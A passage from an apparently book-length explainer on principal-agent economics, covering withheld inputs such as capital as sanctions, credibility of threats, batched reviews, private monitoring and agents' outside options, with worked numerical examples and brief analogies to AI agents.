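Some inputs replace effort rather than complement it. A farmer without herbicide has more to gain from weeding than one who has it, so withholding herbicide may increase effort while the sanction lasts.

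### Capital as the withheld input

Economists have studied withheld inputs most thoroughly in finance, where the input is capital. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) presents a two-period model in which an investor decides whether to fund a firm again based on the results the firm reports. The investor cannot see the true results, so the firm is tempted to hide money rather than to shirk.

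Suppose a project needs 10 of capital in each of two periods and each time returns 30 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The borrower keeps any revenue from the second period because there is no later loan to lose. The second loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 to the borrower, who will hand over up to that much of the first period's revenue to get it. The lender advances 10 and lends another 10 only if the borrower pays 24, which happens with probability 0.8. The lender's average profit is 0.8 × (24 − 10) − 10 = 1.2, so it is willing to lend.

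Without the threat of withholding the second loan, the lender would get none of its money back. But one honest borrower in five has nothing to repay with after the first period and loses the second loan. The project it would have funded would have earned the lender and borrower a combined 14 on average, so the threat leads to an average loss of 2.8 per borrower.

When investors cut off firms that perform badly, they also let a competitor drive a firm out of business by making it perform badly. This is Bolton and Scharfstein's main concern. Investors can discourage it by being more lenient after poor results, but leniency also weakens the firm's own incentives, so the best contract balances the two effects. The same danger arises wherever a third party can influence the signal and would benefit from the agent's removal.

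In *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics*, Clementi and Hopenhayn (2006) let the relationship continue indefinitely and let the lender choose how much to lend each time. A venture succeeds with a fixed probability and otherwise earns nothing. Larger loans bring more revenue after a success, with diminishing returns. The lender cannot see the revenue, but they show that the results are the same if it sees the revenue but not how the borrower uses the funds. The lender can close the firm at any time and recover a fixed scrap value.

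If the lender could see everything, it would lend the same efficient amount in every period, and the firm would neither grow nor shrink. When it can't, the size of the loan depends on how much the firm would lose in the future by reporting a failure. Suppose a loan brings in 150 if the venture succeeds. The firm could report a failure and keep the 150. It will hand the money over only if its prospects after a reported success are worth at least 150 more, in present value, than after a reported failure. A loan that could bring in 300 requires a difference of at least 300.

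The borrower's prospects, which Clementi and Hopenhayn call its equity, therefore rise after each success and fall after each failure. Wide swings lower the firm's total value on average, because a loss of equity reduces that value by more than an equal gain raises it. To keep the swings small, the lender lends less than the efficient amount.

This stops after enough successes, when the borrower's equity is so large that the lender provides the efficient amount in every later period, whatever the results. In Clementi and Hopenhayn's numerical example, with an even chance of success and interest of 1% a quarter, the borrower needs equity worth 50 successful quarters' revenue at full scale. It also stops after enough failures, when the lender closes the firm. When equity is low but not yet zero, the lender decides by lottery whether to close the firm, and closure becomes more likely as equity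 falls.

In the numerical example, lending always rises after a success and falls after a failure, and the changes are proportionally largest for firms with little equity. A firm does not give up after its loan is cut, because a smaller loan leaves less revenue to hide. The temptation shrinks with the input, as it does for the farmer who plants half the field. The cut still does lasting harm, because a smaller firm earns less from its next success. Since the contract makes every borrower honest, the lender closes only firms that have been unlucky.

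The model reproduces several facts about real firms. Older firms are larger on average, grow more slowly and are less likely to fail, and one study of new firms found that the risk of closure rose during most of the first year and then declined. The match is weak evidence that lenders' threats cause these patterns, because Clementi and Hopenhayn note that earlier models produce similar ones without moral hazard. For example, owners may gradually learn how productive their firms are, and those with unproductive firms quit.

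### Why the principal would rather relent

Clementi and Hopenhayn assume that both sides keep to the contract whatever happens. Rasmusen shows what can go wrong without that assumption, using the example of a bank that lends a consumer 11 to buy a car. The car is worth 12 to the consumer but only 7 to the bank. The consumer can work, which brings in 15 but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5, or play, which brings in 8 and takes no effort.

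If the bank always repossesses the car after a default, it can ask for a repayment of 12. A consumer who works and repays ends up with 15 + 12 − 12 − 5 = 10. One who plays cannot repay, loses the car and ends up with 8. The consumer therefore works, and the bank earns 1.

Now suppose the two can renegotiate after a default. The bank can take the car, worth 7, or let the consumer keep it in exchange for the 8 that the consumer has. It prefers the 8. The consumer foresees this and plays, ending up with 8 + 12 − 8 = 12. The bank would lose 3, so it refuses to lend. Asking for a repayment of 30 does not help, because the consumer knows that the bank will settle for 8.

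Renegotiation benefits both sides after a default, but the prospect of it prevents the loan from being made. Rasmusen points out that the same problem arises whenever a punishment destroys value instead of transferring it. A principal has no reason to give back a fine it has collected, but it may be hurting itself by withholding an input. Rasmusen suggests that this may be why American judges are less willing than the public to impose harsh sentences. By the time of the trial, a longer sentence can no longer deter the crime being tried, and it is costly.

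The bank in this example can tell that the consumer played. When effort is hidden and the threat has made the agent work, the principal is even more tempted to relent, because a failure is only bad luck and the principal learns nothing from it about how the agent will work next time. In the example at the start of this section, restoring the input saves the principal 6, and an agent that expects the principal to restore it has no reason to work.

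The principal is less tempted to relent when it has a better alternative use for the input. If the car were worth 9 to the bank, the consumer's 8 would not be enough to buy it back, and the bank would carry out its threat. Clementi and Hopenhayn's contract likewise survives renegotiation if the firm's scrap value is high enough. In the two-period example, the lender loses nothing by refusing the second loan, because that loan would not be repaid. It needs commitment instead to keep its promise to lend again after a success. A firm's threat to withhold computing power from an AI agent is more believable if the firm can immediately use that power for another job than if its computers would stand idle.

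### Making the threat believable

The most direct remedy is to remove the principal's discretion, for example with an automatic rule or by giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from relenting. The rule then punishes unlucky agents as announced. It also prevents the principal from acting on evidence that arrives late, such as proof that a test was faulty, unless the rule allows for such evidence.

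A principal can instead ask the agent to deposit money that the agent forfeits after a failure. This turns the sanction back into a transfer, which the principal has no reason to undo. Rasmusen mentions that contractors on San Francisco's BART subway had to post performance bonds for 100% of the work. Specialized companies issue such bonds for five to twenty times a contractor's net worth and charge 0.6% of the bond a year. Workers with little money usually can't post a deposit. The principal may also be tempted to declare a failure to keep the deposit.

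Reputation can take the place of a formal commitment if the principal deals with many agents. Suppose relenting saves the principal 6, but each of its other agents then shirks once, and the principal loses 1 each time. With more than six other agents, it loses more by relenting than it saves. Reputation works this way only if the other agents learn that the principal relented and expect to deal with it again. Whether it works also depends on how long the punishment lasts, which the next section discusses.

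Replacing the agent lets the principal punish without leaving the input idle. The agent loses access to the input, someone else uses it, and the principal pays only to find and train the newcomer, though this can be expensive, as it was for the ancient landlord. The principal also loses whatever the old agent had learned about the job.

Another remedy is for the principal to know less. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making information about an agent's performance cheaper can weaken incentives, because a better-informed principal finds it harder to commit to its threats. Suppose half of all agents are able. Able agents succeed with probability 0.8 if they work and 0.5 if they shirk, while the rest succeed with probability 0.2 whatever they do. If the principal expects able agents to work, then after a failure it believes the agent is able with probability only 0.2,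 compared with 0.5 for a newcomer. If switching is cheap, the principal will therefore replace the agent out of self-interest, and knowing this gives able agents a reason to work.

If the principal can easily test ability, it tests the agent after a failure and keeps the agent if it is able. Able agents then no longer fear failure, so they shirk. Extra information does harm here because it gives the principal a reason to keep an able agent that has failed, whereas Cowen and Glazer's argument for ignorance relied on a fixed pass mark.

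The drawback of staying ignorant is that the principal dismisses one in five able agents who worked. Staying ignorant can also be difficult, because a principal facing a failure wants to know what went wrong. However, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

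### Shrinking the task when only the principal sees the signal

So far, the agent has seen the same signal as the principal. Often the principal's evidence is private, such as a casual remark from a customer or its own impression of the work. The principal may then punish too readily, because if it can cut pay by reporting a bad signal, it will always report one.

*Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information* (Khalil, Lawarree and Scott, 2013) analyzes this problem in a model of hidden type. The agent knows whether its productivity is high or low. A highly productive agent can pretend to be less productive, produce the smaller output expected of that type with little effort, and keep the difference. The principal receives a private signal of the agent's type, which is correct with probability ν, between ½ and 1.

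One solution is to make sure the principal never profits from a penalty. Economists call this burning money, although in practice the money may go to charity, as fines on American football players do. But if an honest agent expects to lose money through false penalties, the principal has to offer higher pay to attract the agent and can't use the collected penalties to fund it.

Let ξ be the share of agents with low productivity. An extra unit of penalty reduces the rent of highly productive agents by 2ν − 1, and the principal pays that rent with probability 1 − ξ. It burns the unit when an honest agent of low productivity gets a wrong signal, which has probability ξ(1 − ν). The penalty is therefore worthwhile only if

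(1 − ξ)(2ν − 1) > ξ(1 − ν), or ν > 1/(2 − ξ).

The signal has to be right more than two thirds of the time if half of the agents have low productivity, and more than 83% of the time if 80% do.

If the signal arrives before the work is done, the principal can do better by cutting the task and the pay together. Suppose it cuts the task by 5 units of output and the pay by 5. The principal neither gains nor loses, so it has no reason to lie about its signal. An honest agent loses 5 in pay but saves effort worth, say, 3, for a net loss of 2. The penalty is larger for a highly productive agent that was pretending to be less productive. It produces the same output more easily, so it saves perhaps 1 in effort, for a net loss of 4.

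Rescaling the task works because the principal values effort for the output it produces while the agent cares about its cost, whereas a dollar is worth the same to both. Khalil and colleagues find that rescaling helps the principal at any accuracy above ½, and that the principal burns no money. The exceptions are special cases, such as a construction project that cannot shrink below a safe minimum, and even then the principal burns money only if the signal is accurate enough.

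Withholding an input has a similar advantage, because the lost output that makes the principal reluctant to carry out its threat also makes it reluctant to punish on a pretext. The principal will not punish at all if it loses too much by doing so, and will punish everyone if it gains. Rescaling works in the model because the principal is exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, which real principals may find hard to arrange.

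An outside auditor does not necessarily solve the problem. If the auditor and the agent can collude, the principal has to pay the auditor at least as much for an unfavorable report as the agent would pay to suppress it. That costs the principal as much as burning the penalty. Rescaling does not help against bribery, because the auditor does not care about the output. Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should prefer its own early signal to an auditor's report unless collusion is difficult.

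The result requires commitment to the contract and a signal that arrives early. If the hidden problem is effort rather than type, evidence about the effort arrives only after the agent has made it, so the principal can shrink only the next task. As in the other models, the penalized agents are innocent, because the contract makes every agent truthful and any signal that contradicts an agent's claim is therefore wrong.

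### Audits, lighter work and dismissal

A smaller task is a penalty in that model because pay falls with it, but for someone on a fixed salary, less work is a reward. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies an immigration authority that employs a visa officer at a fixed wage. The officer has to read each file carefully to learn whether the applicant qualifies, and may also be biased, for example toward rejecting applicants from a certain country whatever the evidence.

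The authority can audit a file at a cost, and the audit reveals without error whether the officer did the work and decided correctly. The authority can also let the officer do less work, or dismiss the officer. An officer who fails an audit loses the job, so the officer will read the file only if the chance of an audit times the value of keeping the job is at least equal to the effort of reading, valued in the same units. If the effort is valued at 3 and the job at 30, the authority has to audit one file in ten. If the job is valued at 60, one in twenty is enough.

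The prospect of lighter work makes the job more valuable to the officer, so the authority can audit less today. Ahmadzadeh calls this snowballing. A promise of lighter work after, say, ten clean audits reduces the need for audits at all ten stages, but the authority bears the loss from lighter work only once. In the best arrangement for the authority, the officer therefore always has some chance of earning lighter work, however cheap audits are or harmful a wrong decision is. When audits are very cheap, though, the reward comes only after many of them, and the authority gains very little from offering it.

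Dismissal depends on the officer's bias. An officer with little or no bias who always complies keeps the job. The authority audits both approvals and rejections, though rejections more often, and audits less after a clean audit. If the officer is strongly biased toward rejection, the authority stops auditing approvals. It deters wrongful rejections by auditing some rejections and counting unaudited ones against the officer. After a long enough run of unaudited rejections, it dismisses the officer, even if every one of them was correct.

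Ahmadzadeh shows that this eventually happens to every officer whose bias is strong enough. The bias is strong enough if the officer's average enjoyment from correct rejections outweighs the effort of reading the files. For example, if 40% of applicants deserve rejection and the officer values each correct rejection at 10, the average enjoyment is 4, which outweighs the reading effort of 3. Audits are always accurate in this model, so the officer's bad luck comes from which files arrive and which of them the authority happens to audit.

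Ahmadzadeh does not assume that the authority can commit to its plans. Dismissal is still possible because expectations about it can be self-fulfilling. An officer who expects to be dismissed has no reason to work, so the authority expects no work and has no reason to keep paying. Permanent retirement on full pay is not possible because the authority would rather dismiss an officer who will never work again, so the reward for good service has to include some work. An authority that could commit would sometimes grant full retirement, because the prospect of it makes many earlier audits unnecessary.

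This is a weaker form of credibility than Rasmusen's bank needed. Neither the authority nor the officer would abandon the dismissal unilaterally, but both would gain from agreeing to forget the past and start again, an agreement that Ahmadzadeh's equilibrium rules out.

If the authority in the model can also vary the officer's pay and values correct decisions highly enough, it does best by never dismissing an officer who complies and never offering lighter work. Instead, it pays one bonus after a clean audit to compensate the officer for effort, and another after an unaudited approval to offset the bias. The authority still audits, but neither side loses output to discipline. By this reasoning, a principal should withhold work or inputs mainly when it cannot adjust pay, for instance because salaries are fixed or the agent has no use for money.

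### When many agents fail together

Even a principal that can commit may have too many agents to punish. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) considers a manager whose workers gain access to a new technology that usually increases output but is occasionally flawed and reduces it to zero. Each worker can investigate the technology at a cost before using it, and gets a reasonably reliable answer. The manager pays workers extra for using the technology, before anyone knows whether it works, and can later replace those whose production failed.

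The manager hires the cheapest replacements first, so each further replacement costs at least as much as the one before. All workers rely on the same technology, so they tend to fail together. Suppose investigation is worth 1 per worker to the manager, all workers fail one time in ten even when they investigate, and replacing n workers costs 0.2n². With 20 workers, the threat to replace those who fail is worth 20 and costs 8 on average. With 50, it is worth 50 and costs 50. With 100, it is worth 100 and costs 200, so the manager does not make the threat and nobody investigates.

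Tenev calls this a "too many to fail" problem. A technology that is useful to more people can reduce expected output by raising the number of users beyond what the manager can afford to punish. Workers who happen to discover the flaw keep using the technology because they earn more by doing so and expect no punishment. Tenev stresses that the cause is the rising cost of replacement, not a lack of commitment, since the model assumes the manager can commit fully.

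One of Tenev's examples is the formula that banks used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Interviews with practitioners showed widespread dissatisfaction with such formulas as early as 2006, but banks kept using them. Another example is generative AI, which many employees may adopt without checking whether it suits their work. A firm might find that a language model writes good code, which the firm can test quickly, and then let staff use the same model to summarize legal documents.

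These examples illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. Many bank employees lost their jobs after 2008, which the simple form of the model does not predict. Tenev replies that firms were shrinking anyway, and that no single employee could have changed the odds of a crash by being more careful.

The rising cost of replacement also gives agents a reason to use the same methods as each other. An agent that fails alone after trying an unusual method is easy to replace, so it is safer to do what everyone else does, even if they all fail. Tenev cites research which found that the prospect of government bailouts in a general downturn can lead banks to make similar investments.

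A manager who cannot punish everyone can still announce who will be punished first. If the rule is to dismiss the most senior person in any group that fails, that person will investigate. The next most senior is then first in line among those who might shirk, so that person will investigate too, and so on down the list. Tenev compares this to a police officer who can stop only one car but always stops the first in any group of speeders. The rule works only if everyone knows the order of punishment, but workers may not know who else is using the technology, or may all have started on the same day.

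Paying workers for what they produce removes the problem, because withholding bonuses from a hundred people costs the manager no more per person than withholding one from a single worker. Tenev therefore warns that a cap on bonuses, such as the European Union's 2013 limit of 100% of a banker's salary, or 200% with shareholders' approval, may increase the risk it is meant to reduce. If failures take years to appear, an annual bonus is paid too early to help, and the employer needs either the right to reclaim it or to pay in shares that lose value when the project fails.

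## Sanctions in a repeated relationship

A principal and an agent who expect to deal with each other again can do without a contract. After a bad result, the principal withholds the input for a while and then restores it. The agent works because it wants future access to the input. Farmers in Malawi, for example, repaid one year's loan partly to get the next. The threat works only if the agent will still be there when the input is withheld, which is not true of every AI agent.

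Suppose the agent does one task per period. If it has the input and works, it earns v = 10 per period, net of effort. Shirking would add g = 3, the value of the effort saved. Without the input, the agent earns nothing. The principal earns 5 per period from an agent that works and loses 5 on one that shirks, so it would not supply an agent it expected to shirk. After a bad signal, the agent spends a spell without the input and then returns with a clean record. Assume for now that the principal carries out this threat and that the agent has nowhere better to go during the spell.

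### A loss that patience does not reduce

Let V be the present value of the agent's future when it has the input, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. A spell lowers the value of its future by B, measured in the next period. Then

V = v + δ[V − (1 − p)B].

The agent works if δ(p − q)B ≥ g. The principal has no reason to make the spell any longer than it must, so δB = g/(p − q). Putting this into the equation for V gives the agent's average payoff per period:

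(1 − δ)V = v − (1 − p)·g/(p − q) = v − g/(L − 1).

The agent's average payoff is therefore g/(L − 1) lower than under full cooperation. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) derived this loss in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* for partners who cannot see each other's effort. It has the same form as the average loss from a single sanction, but the agent now bears it in every period.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, L is 2.5 and the loss is 2 per period, so the agent averages 8 instead of 10. The formula no longer contains δ, so a more patient agent loses just as much. However patient the agent is, the sanction has to impose a loss with a present value of 10, and bad luck triggers it in one period out of five.

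The less patient the agent, the longer the spell of exclusion must be. In each period of exclusion, a very patient agent loses the 8 it would otherwise have averaged, so an average spell of 1.25 periods is enough, which the principal can arrange by choosing at random between one period and two. If δ is 0.6, the spell must last about three and a half periods. If δ is below about 0.56, even permanent exclusion is too weak.

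The principal loses too, because a very patient agent spends a fifth of its time without the input. The principal forgoes 5 in each of those periods, or 1 per period on average. Together the two sides lose 3 per period, which equals the cost of the effort.

The agent's loss grows quickly as the signal gets worse. With the checker that passes 90% of good outcomes and 20% of bad ones, L falls to 1.875 and the loss rises to about 3.4 per period, which is more than the effort itself takes from the agent's payoff. The agent always works when it has the input, but it is now without it about a third of the time.

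### Judging more often

Pearce and colleagues distinguish three changes that might seem to make cooperation easier: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between the agent's decisions, and a shorter delay before information arrives. These changes are equivalent only when monitoring is perfect. When it is noisy, judging the agent more often can make cooperation harder.

Suppose that a working agent's measured output over a day exceeds a shirking agent's by one standard deviation of the noise, on average. The principal counts a result as bad if it is closer to a shirker's average than to a worker's. L is then about 2.2, and if a day's effort costs 3, the agent loses 2.4 a day. If the agent instead chooses its effort four times a day and the principal judges each quarter separately, each decision involves only a quarter of the effort, but the evidence about it is so weak that L falls to 1.5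 and the daily loss rises to 6.1. With hourly decisions and judgments around the clock, the loss would be about 17 a day, which is more than the whole payoff of 10, so the arrangement breaks down.

The result is different if the evidence is rare accidents. If a working agent has an accident once in a hundred days and a shirking agent once in ten, an accident is ten times as likely under shirking whether the principal checks daily or hourly, so the loss stays at about 0.33 a day.

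In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), the principal chooses what kind of evidence to collect, and more precise evidence costs more. If the principal always wants effort, it should look for rare, fairly precise bad news and dismiss the agent as soon as such news arrives. A medical board, for example, would look for strong signs of malpractice instead of adding up weak complaints. The longer the agent has lasted, the more it has to lose, so the principal can make the bad news rarer and more precise. This fits evidence that employees become less likely to leave or lose a job the longer they have held it, though learning about who suits the job could produce the same pattern.

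### One review for many tasks

The principal can also wait and judge several results together. Suppose it reviews two tasks at a time and sanctions the agent only if both fail. An agent that works on both tasks faces the sanction with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it shirks on one, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A sanction of 50 therefore adds 0.06 × 50 = 3 to the expected penalty for shirking, which is just enough to deter it on either task. The expected loss for an agent that works on both tasks is 0.04 × 50 = 2, the same as it was for one task.

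If the principal sanctions only when all T tasks fail, the expected loss for the whole review is g/(L − 1), however large T is, so the loss per task falls as 1/T. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) shows that this rule wastes the least when there is no limit on the sanction. The saving comes from using one threat for all T tasks, not from stronger evidence about any one of them.

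The table ignores discounting and assumes that the agent learns nothing until the review is over.

| Tasks per review | When the principal sanctions | Sanction needed | Chance that a working agent suffers it | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task fails | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 2 | Both fail | 50 | 4% | 1 |
| 5 | All five fail | 6,250 | 0.03% | 0.4 |
| 10 | All ten fail | 19.5 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
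| 10 | Fewer than 6 succeed | 151 | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| 100 | Fewer than 70 succeed | about 2,200 | 0.6% | 0.13 |

The last two rows use a quota, which is closer to the reviews in Radner's (1985) *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*. There, the principal pays the agent the same amount throughout a review phase and then counts the successes. If the agent has met the quota, a new review phase begins. Otherwise, the two sides first go through a penalty phase in which they deal with each other as strangers would.

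The quota is set somewhat below the number of successes expected from an honest agent. In a review of 100 tasks, an honest agent averages 80 successes, with a standard deviation of 4. A quota of 70 leaves a margin of 10, so the agent rarely fails through bad luck, while an agent that shirked throughout would reach the quota only about once in 25,000 reviews. Radner makes the margin grow faster than the noise but more slowly than the number of tasks. As reviews get longer, wrongful penalties then become rare, and the agent can use the margin to shirk on only a small share of the tasks. If both sides are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to full cooperation. Patience makes longer reviews possible, so it helps here even though it made no difference when the principal judged each task separately.

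### What the agent must not know

All of this depends on the agent not learning how it is doing. In the two-task review, an agent that hears its first task succeeded is safe from punishment, so it has no reason to work on the second. To keep it working, the principal would need a separate threat for the second task, and the loss would return to 2 per task. Fuchs proves that if the two sides don't discount the future, any informative feedback during the review makes the least wasteful contract unworkable.

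Radner points out the same weakness in quotas. In the 100-task review, a working agent typically reaches 70 successes after about 88 tasks and could slack off on the remaining 12. An agent that has fallen too far behind to reach the quota has no reason to work either. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the agent, and making the penalty phase longer the further the agent falls short. These changes would probably help, but Radner does not know whether they would be the best possible arrangement.

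Keeping the agent ignorant is often impractical. A farmer sees the harvest before the lender does, and a programmer can usually run the tests. Ignorance is easier to maintain when the evidence comes from the principal's customers or from an inspection that the agent doesn't attend.

The sanction must also be large enough, but an agent can lose at most its whole future with the principal. Suppose the principal can exclude the agent permanently and does so only if every task in a review fails. The longest workable review then covers two tasks if the agent discounts each further task by 5%, three at 1%, and only five at 0.1%. A quota makes better use of a limited sanction. At 1%, a review of ten tasks with a quota of six is workable, and the loss is 0.5 per task, compared with 0.67 for the three-task review.

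Fuchs adds that a principal dealing with a less patient agent should not usually discard the agent's record after each review. An old failure remains useful evidence, and using it lets the principal dismiss fewer agents who are exerting effort. The best rule is complicated, and Fuchs describes only some of its properties. For example, replacing a past failure with a success should never make dismissal more likely.

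The advantage of hidden results may be smaller in other settings. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare arrangements where a principal keeps the signals private with ones where everyone sees them. If the signals distinguish well enough between different kinds of misconduct, waste shrinks at the same rate in both as the parties become more patient.

### Reviewing part-way

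Feedback weakens incentives, so it is puzzling that organizations review people in the middle of a job. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on limited rewards. An agent works on a project for a fixed period, and the project's output is effort plus noise. The principal can pay the agent at most M. Neither of them sees the output until the end, unless the principal schedules a single review partway through, which shows both of them the output so far.

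Without a review, the best contract pays M if the final output clears a pass mark and nothing otherwise. The agent's rent equals the effort cost divided by Λ − 1, where Λ is the probability of earning the reward by working divided by the probability of earning it by shirking. This is the reward version of g/(L − 1), except that the rent goes to the agent instead of being wasted. If M is large, paying it only for a very rare success nearly eliminates the rent, much as Mirrlees's rare penalties nearly eliminated the agent's losses. A review would then only split the evidence into two weaker parts.

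If M is small, the principal runs out of rewards. It already has to leave the agent some rent to motivate the second half of the project, and a review lets it use that rent to reward the first half as well. The best policy has at most four outcomes. If the score is very poor, the principal dismisses the agent without pay. An agent with a middling score continues under a hard final standard, and one with a good score continues under an easier one, which makes the rest of the job worth more. For an exceptional score, the principal may pay M at once and release the agent from the remaining work.

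In a numerical example, the project lasts 1.5 units of time and effort costs 0.6 per unit. With M = 2, just above the 1.96 needed to get any effort without a review, a review at the best time, 1.09, raises the principal's payoff from 0.195 to 0.239. With M = 5, a review at any time lowers the payoff. If M is slightly too small to produce effort throughout the project, a review can make such effort possible.

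A very early review always hurts in this model. After a short time the score is almost pure noise, yet the principal has to tie large rewards to it to motivate even that short stretch of work. Cetemen and colleagues conclude that brief probation periods must serve another purpose, such as finding out whether a new employee is suitable. With evidence such as rare accidents, which can be informative even over short periods, an early review need not hurt as much.

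A withheld input resembles the case of a small M, since the input has limited value to the agent. A principal that relies on future access as an incentive may therefore gain from a review part-way through, even though it loses some of the benefit of keeping the agent uninformed. However, the model assumes that the principal can commit to the whole plan and that the agent cannot observe its own progress between reviews.

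### When only the principal sees the signal

If the agent cannot see the results, the principal can again gain by reporting failures that did not happen, which is the problem Khalil and colleagues studied.

*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) solves this by making the principal indifferent between paying a bonus and withholding it. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 10 after a success, which is just enough to make the agent work. The relationship is worth 100 to the principal from then on, and the agent earns no more than it could elsewhere. If the principal withholds the bonus, the two sides end the relationship with probability 10%. The principal saves 10 but expects to lose 10, so it has no reason to lie about the outcome. An agent that works fails one time in five, so the relationship ends with probability 2% per period, an expected loss of 2. This loss is again g/(L − 1),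 but now the principal bears it.

Fuchs shows that the principal can do without bonuses. In his model, the principal can match the results of any contract with one in which the agent receives a constant wage, gets no feedback on its performance, and works until the principal dismisses it. Dismissal replaces graded penalties because a fine would tempt the principal to invent failures. In the simplest version, the wage equals the full expected value of the work. The principal is then equally well off keeping or dismissing the agent, and any profit has to come from a payment at the start. Fuchs suggests that being able to do without bonuses may be one reason why only about a quarter of workers in one study reported bonuses based on subjective evaluations.

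A second agent can make the waste unnecessary. If the principal promises a fixed prize to whichever of two agents does better, it pays the same amount whatever it reports. In the running example, a prize of 20 is enough to make both work. An input can serve as the prize if the agent that performs worse loses it to the other. But the agents may then collude or sabotage each other, and the principal may favor one of them in return for a bribe.

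### When extra evidence makes the principal too strict

A principal with private evidence may also be unable to stop itself from using all of it. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, distinguishes a signal's statistical power, which depends on the likelihood ratio L, from its incentive power, which depends on the signal gap. Adding a signal with a large gap but a low L to a good monitoring system can destroy cooperation.

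For example, suppose a serious fault appears in 1% of a working agent's tasks and 10% of a shirking agent's. L is 10, so the loss from sanctions is 0.33 per period. The principal then starts reading the agent's reports, which look sloppy 45% of the time if the agent works and 70% if it shirks. If the principal fails the agent for either a fault or a sloppy report, and the two are independent, the signal gap triples from 0.09 to 0.27. But L falls to 1.6, and the loss rises to 5 per period. If the relationship is worth 4 per period to the two sides together, the loss now exceeds that value and the relationship is no longer worth having.

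The principal would do better to ignore sloppy reports, but in Zhu's model it can't, because its reports are private and effort is a matter of degree. Wages and severance terms leave the principal indifferent between passing and failing the agent, so it cares only about how hard the agent works today. The agent works hardest when every bad sign counts against it, so the principal counts every one. Both sides foresee this and agree on a contract with milder consequences for failing. If the typical bad sign is weak enough, the best contract has no consequences for failing, and the agent makes no effort.

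The principals in Crémer's and Zhu's models would both gain from having less information. Crémer's is too lenient because it can see that an agent who failed is capable, whereas Zhu's is too harsh.

Whether the collapse occurs depends on what we assume a principal can commit to. In the models of Levin and Fuchs, better monitoring never hurts, because the principal can follow a lenient rule whenever it is indifferent. In *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018), Zhu considers this a hidden form of commitment and rules it out with a stricter definition of equilibrium. Under that definition, each pass-or-fail report depends only on performance since the last one, so the principal also loses the benefit of letting a long record build up. A principal with a written policy of ignoring minor faults, and a reputation for keeping to it, would avoid the problem.

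### Small shocks to the principal's payoff

A principal that reports performance truthfully only because it is indifferent between paying a bonus and withholding it may stop doing so when its payoffs change slightly. *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2024) adds small changes in the value of the relationship that only the principal sees. These can be as small as whether the principal has a pen and checkbook handy. A principal that learns next year's revenue will be slightly higher than usual strictly prefers to pay the bonus and keep the agent, while one that learns it will be slightly lower prefers to withhold the bonus and risk ending the relationship. The decision no longer depends on how the agent performed, so the agent has no reason to work.

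This argument undermines Levin's bonuses as well as Fuchs's reviews and dismissals. It holds only if the shocks persist at least slightly. If each shock were independent of the last, the principal could report now and delay the consequences until the current shock no longer mattered.

One reply is that most people slightly prefer to be honest, so a principal who is otherwise indifferent would be honest. Bhaskar and colleagues answer that a principal could just as plausibly prefer to pay an agent it believes has worked. If it expects the agent always to work, it will believe the agent has worked whatever the result, and the signal will again have no effect on whether it pays.

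One remedy uses what the agent knows. The agent shirks occasionally. At the end of each period, the agent reports whether it worked and, at the same time, the principal reports whether the result was good. If the reports don't match, the relationship is slightly more likely to end and the agent pays a small fine. Suppose the agent works 90% of the time. The principal then expects the agent to report work with probability 94% after a good result and 78% after a bad one. Because these probabilities differ, suitable penalties can make honesty strictly better for the principal. If the agent always worked, the principal would expect the same report after every result, so comparing the reports could not reveal a lie.

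The remedy extends to long reviews. In one version, the agent shirks on one task chosen at random, which makes Fuchs's reviews robust to the shocks. But Bhaskar and colleagues consider those reviews unrealistic, because an agent that shirks on all ten tasks still passes 99.9% of the time, so only an enormous sanction deters it. Their other version sets a demanding target, like a sales quota, and a bonus close to the cost of the effort. It also approaches full cooperation when both sides are very patient.

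None of this is necessary if both sides see the signal, as with a harvest or a shared test report, because the principal can't misreport it. But the agent can then keep count of its own results, so the principal loses most of the saving from long reviews.

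## What changes when the agent can leave

An agent with another source of the input, or another buyer for its work, does not have to sit through a sanction. Suppose that having the input is worth V to the agent, being without it is worth W, and leaving is worth u. An agent that cannot leave loses V − W when the principal withholds the input. An agent that can leave after seeing the signal takes whichever is better, W or u, so it loses only

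B = V − max(W, u).

Let V = 20 and W = 0, and keep p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and c = 3, so that the principal needs a sanction of at least 10. An agent that cannot leave faces a sanction of 20. Working gives it 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 on average and shirking gives it 0.5 × 20 = 10, so it works. Now suppose the agent can leave after a bad signal for something worth 12. The sanction falls to 8, below the required 10. Working now gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 12 − 3 = 15.4 on average, while shirking gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16. The agent therefore shirks, and its average payoff is 3 higher than when it could not leave.

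| Value of leaving after a bad signal (u) | Sanction | Does the agent work? | Chance of success | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or captive | 20 | Yes | 80% | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | Yes | 80% | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 80% | 15 |
| 12 | 8 | No | 50% | 16 |
| 16 | 4 | No | 50% | 18 |

Up to u = 10, the option to leave does not reduce the agent's effort. An agent that cannot leave faces twice the sanction needed to make it work, so a modest outside option only reduces the excess. Above 10, effort drops abruptly to zero. The agent's payoff rises smoothly through this threshold, but the principal's chance of success falls by 30 percentage points.

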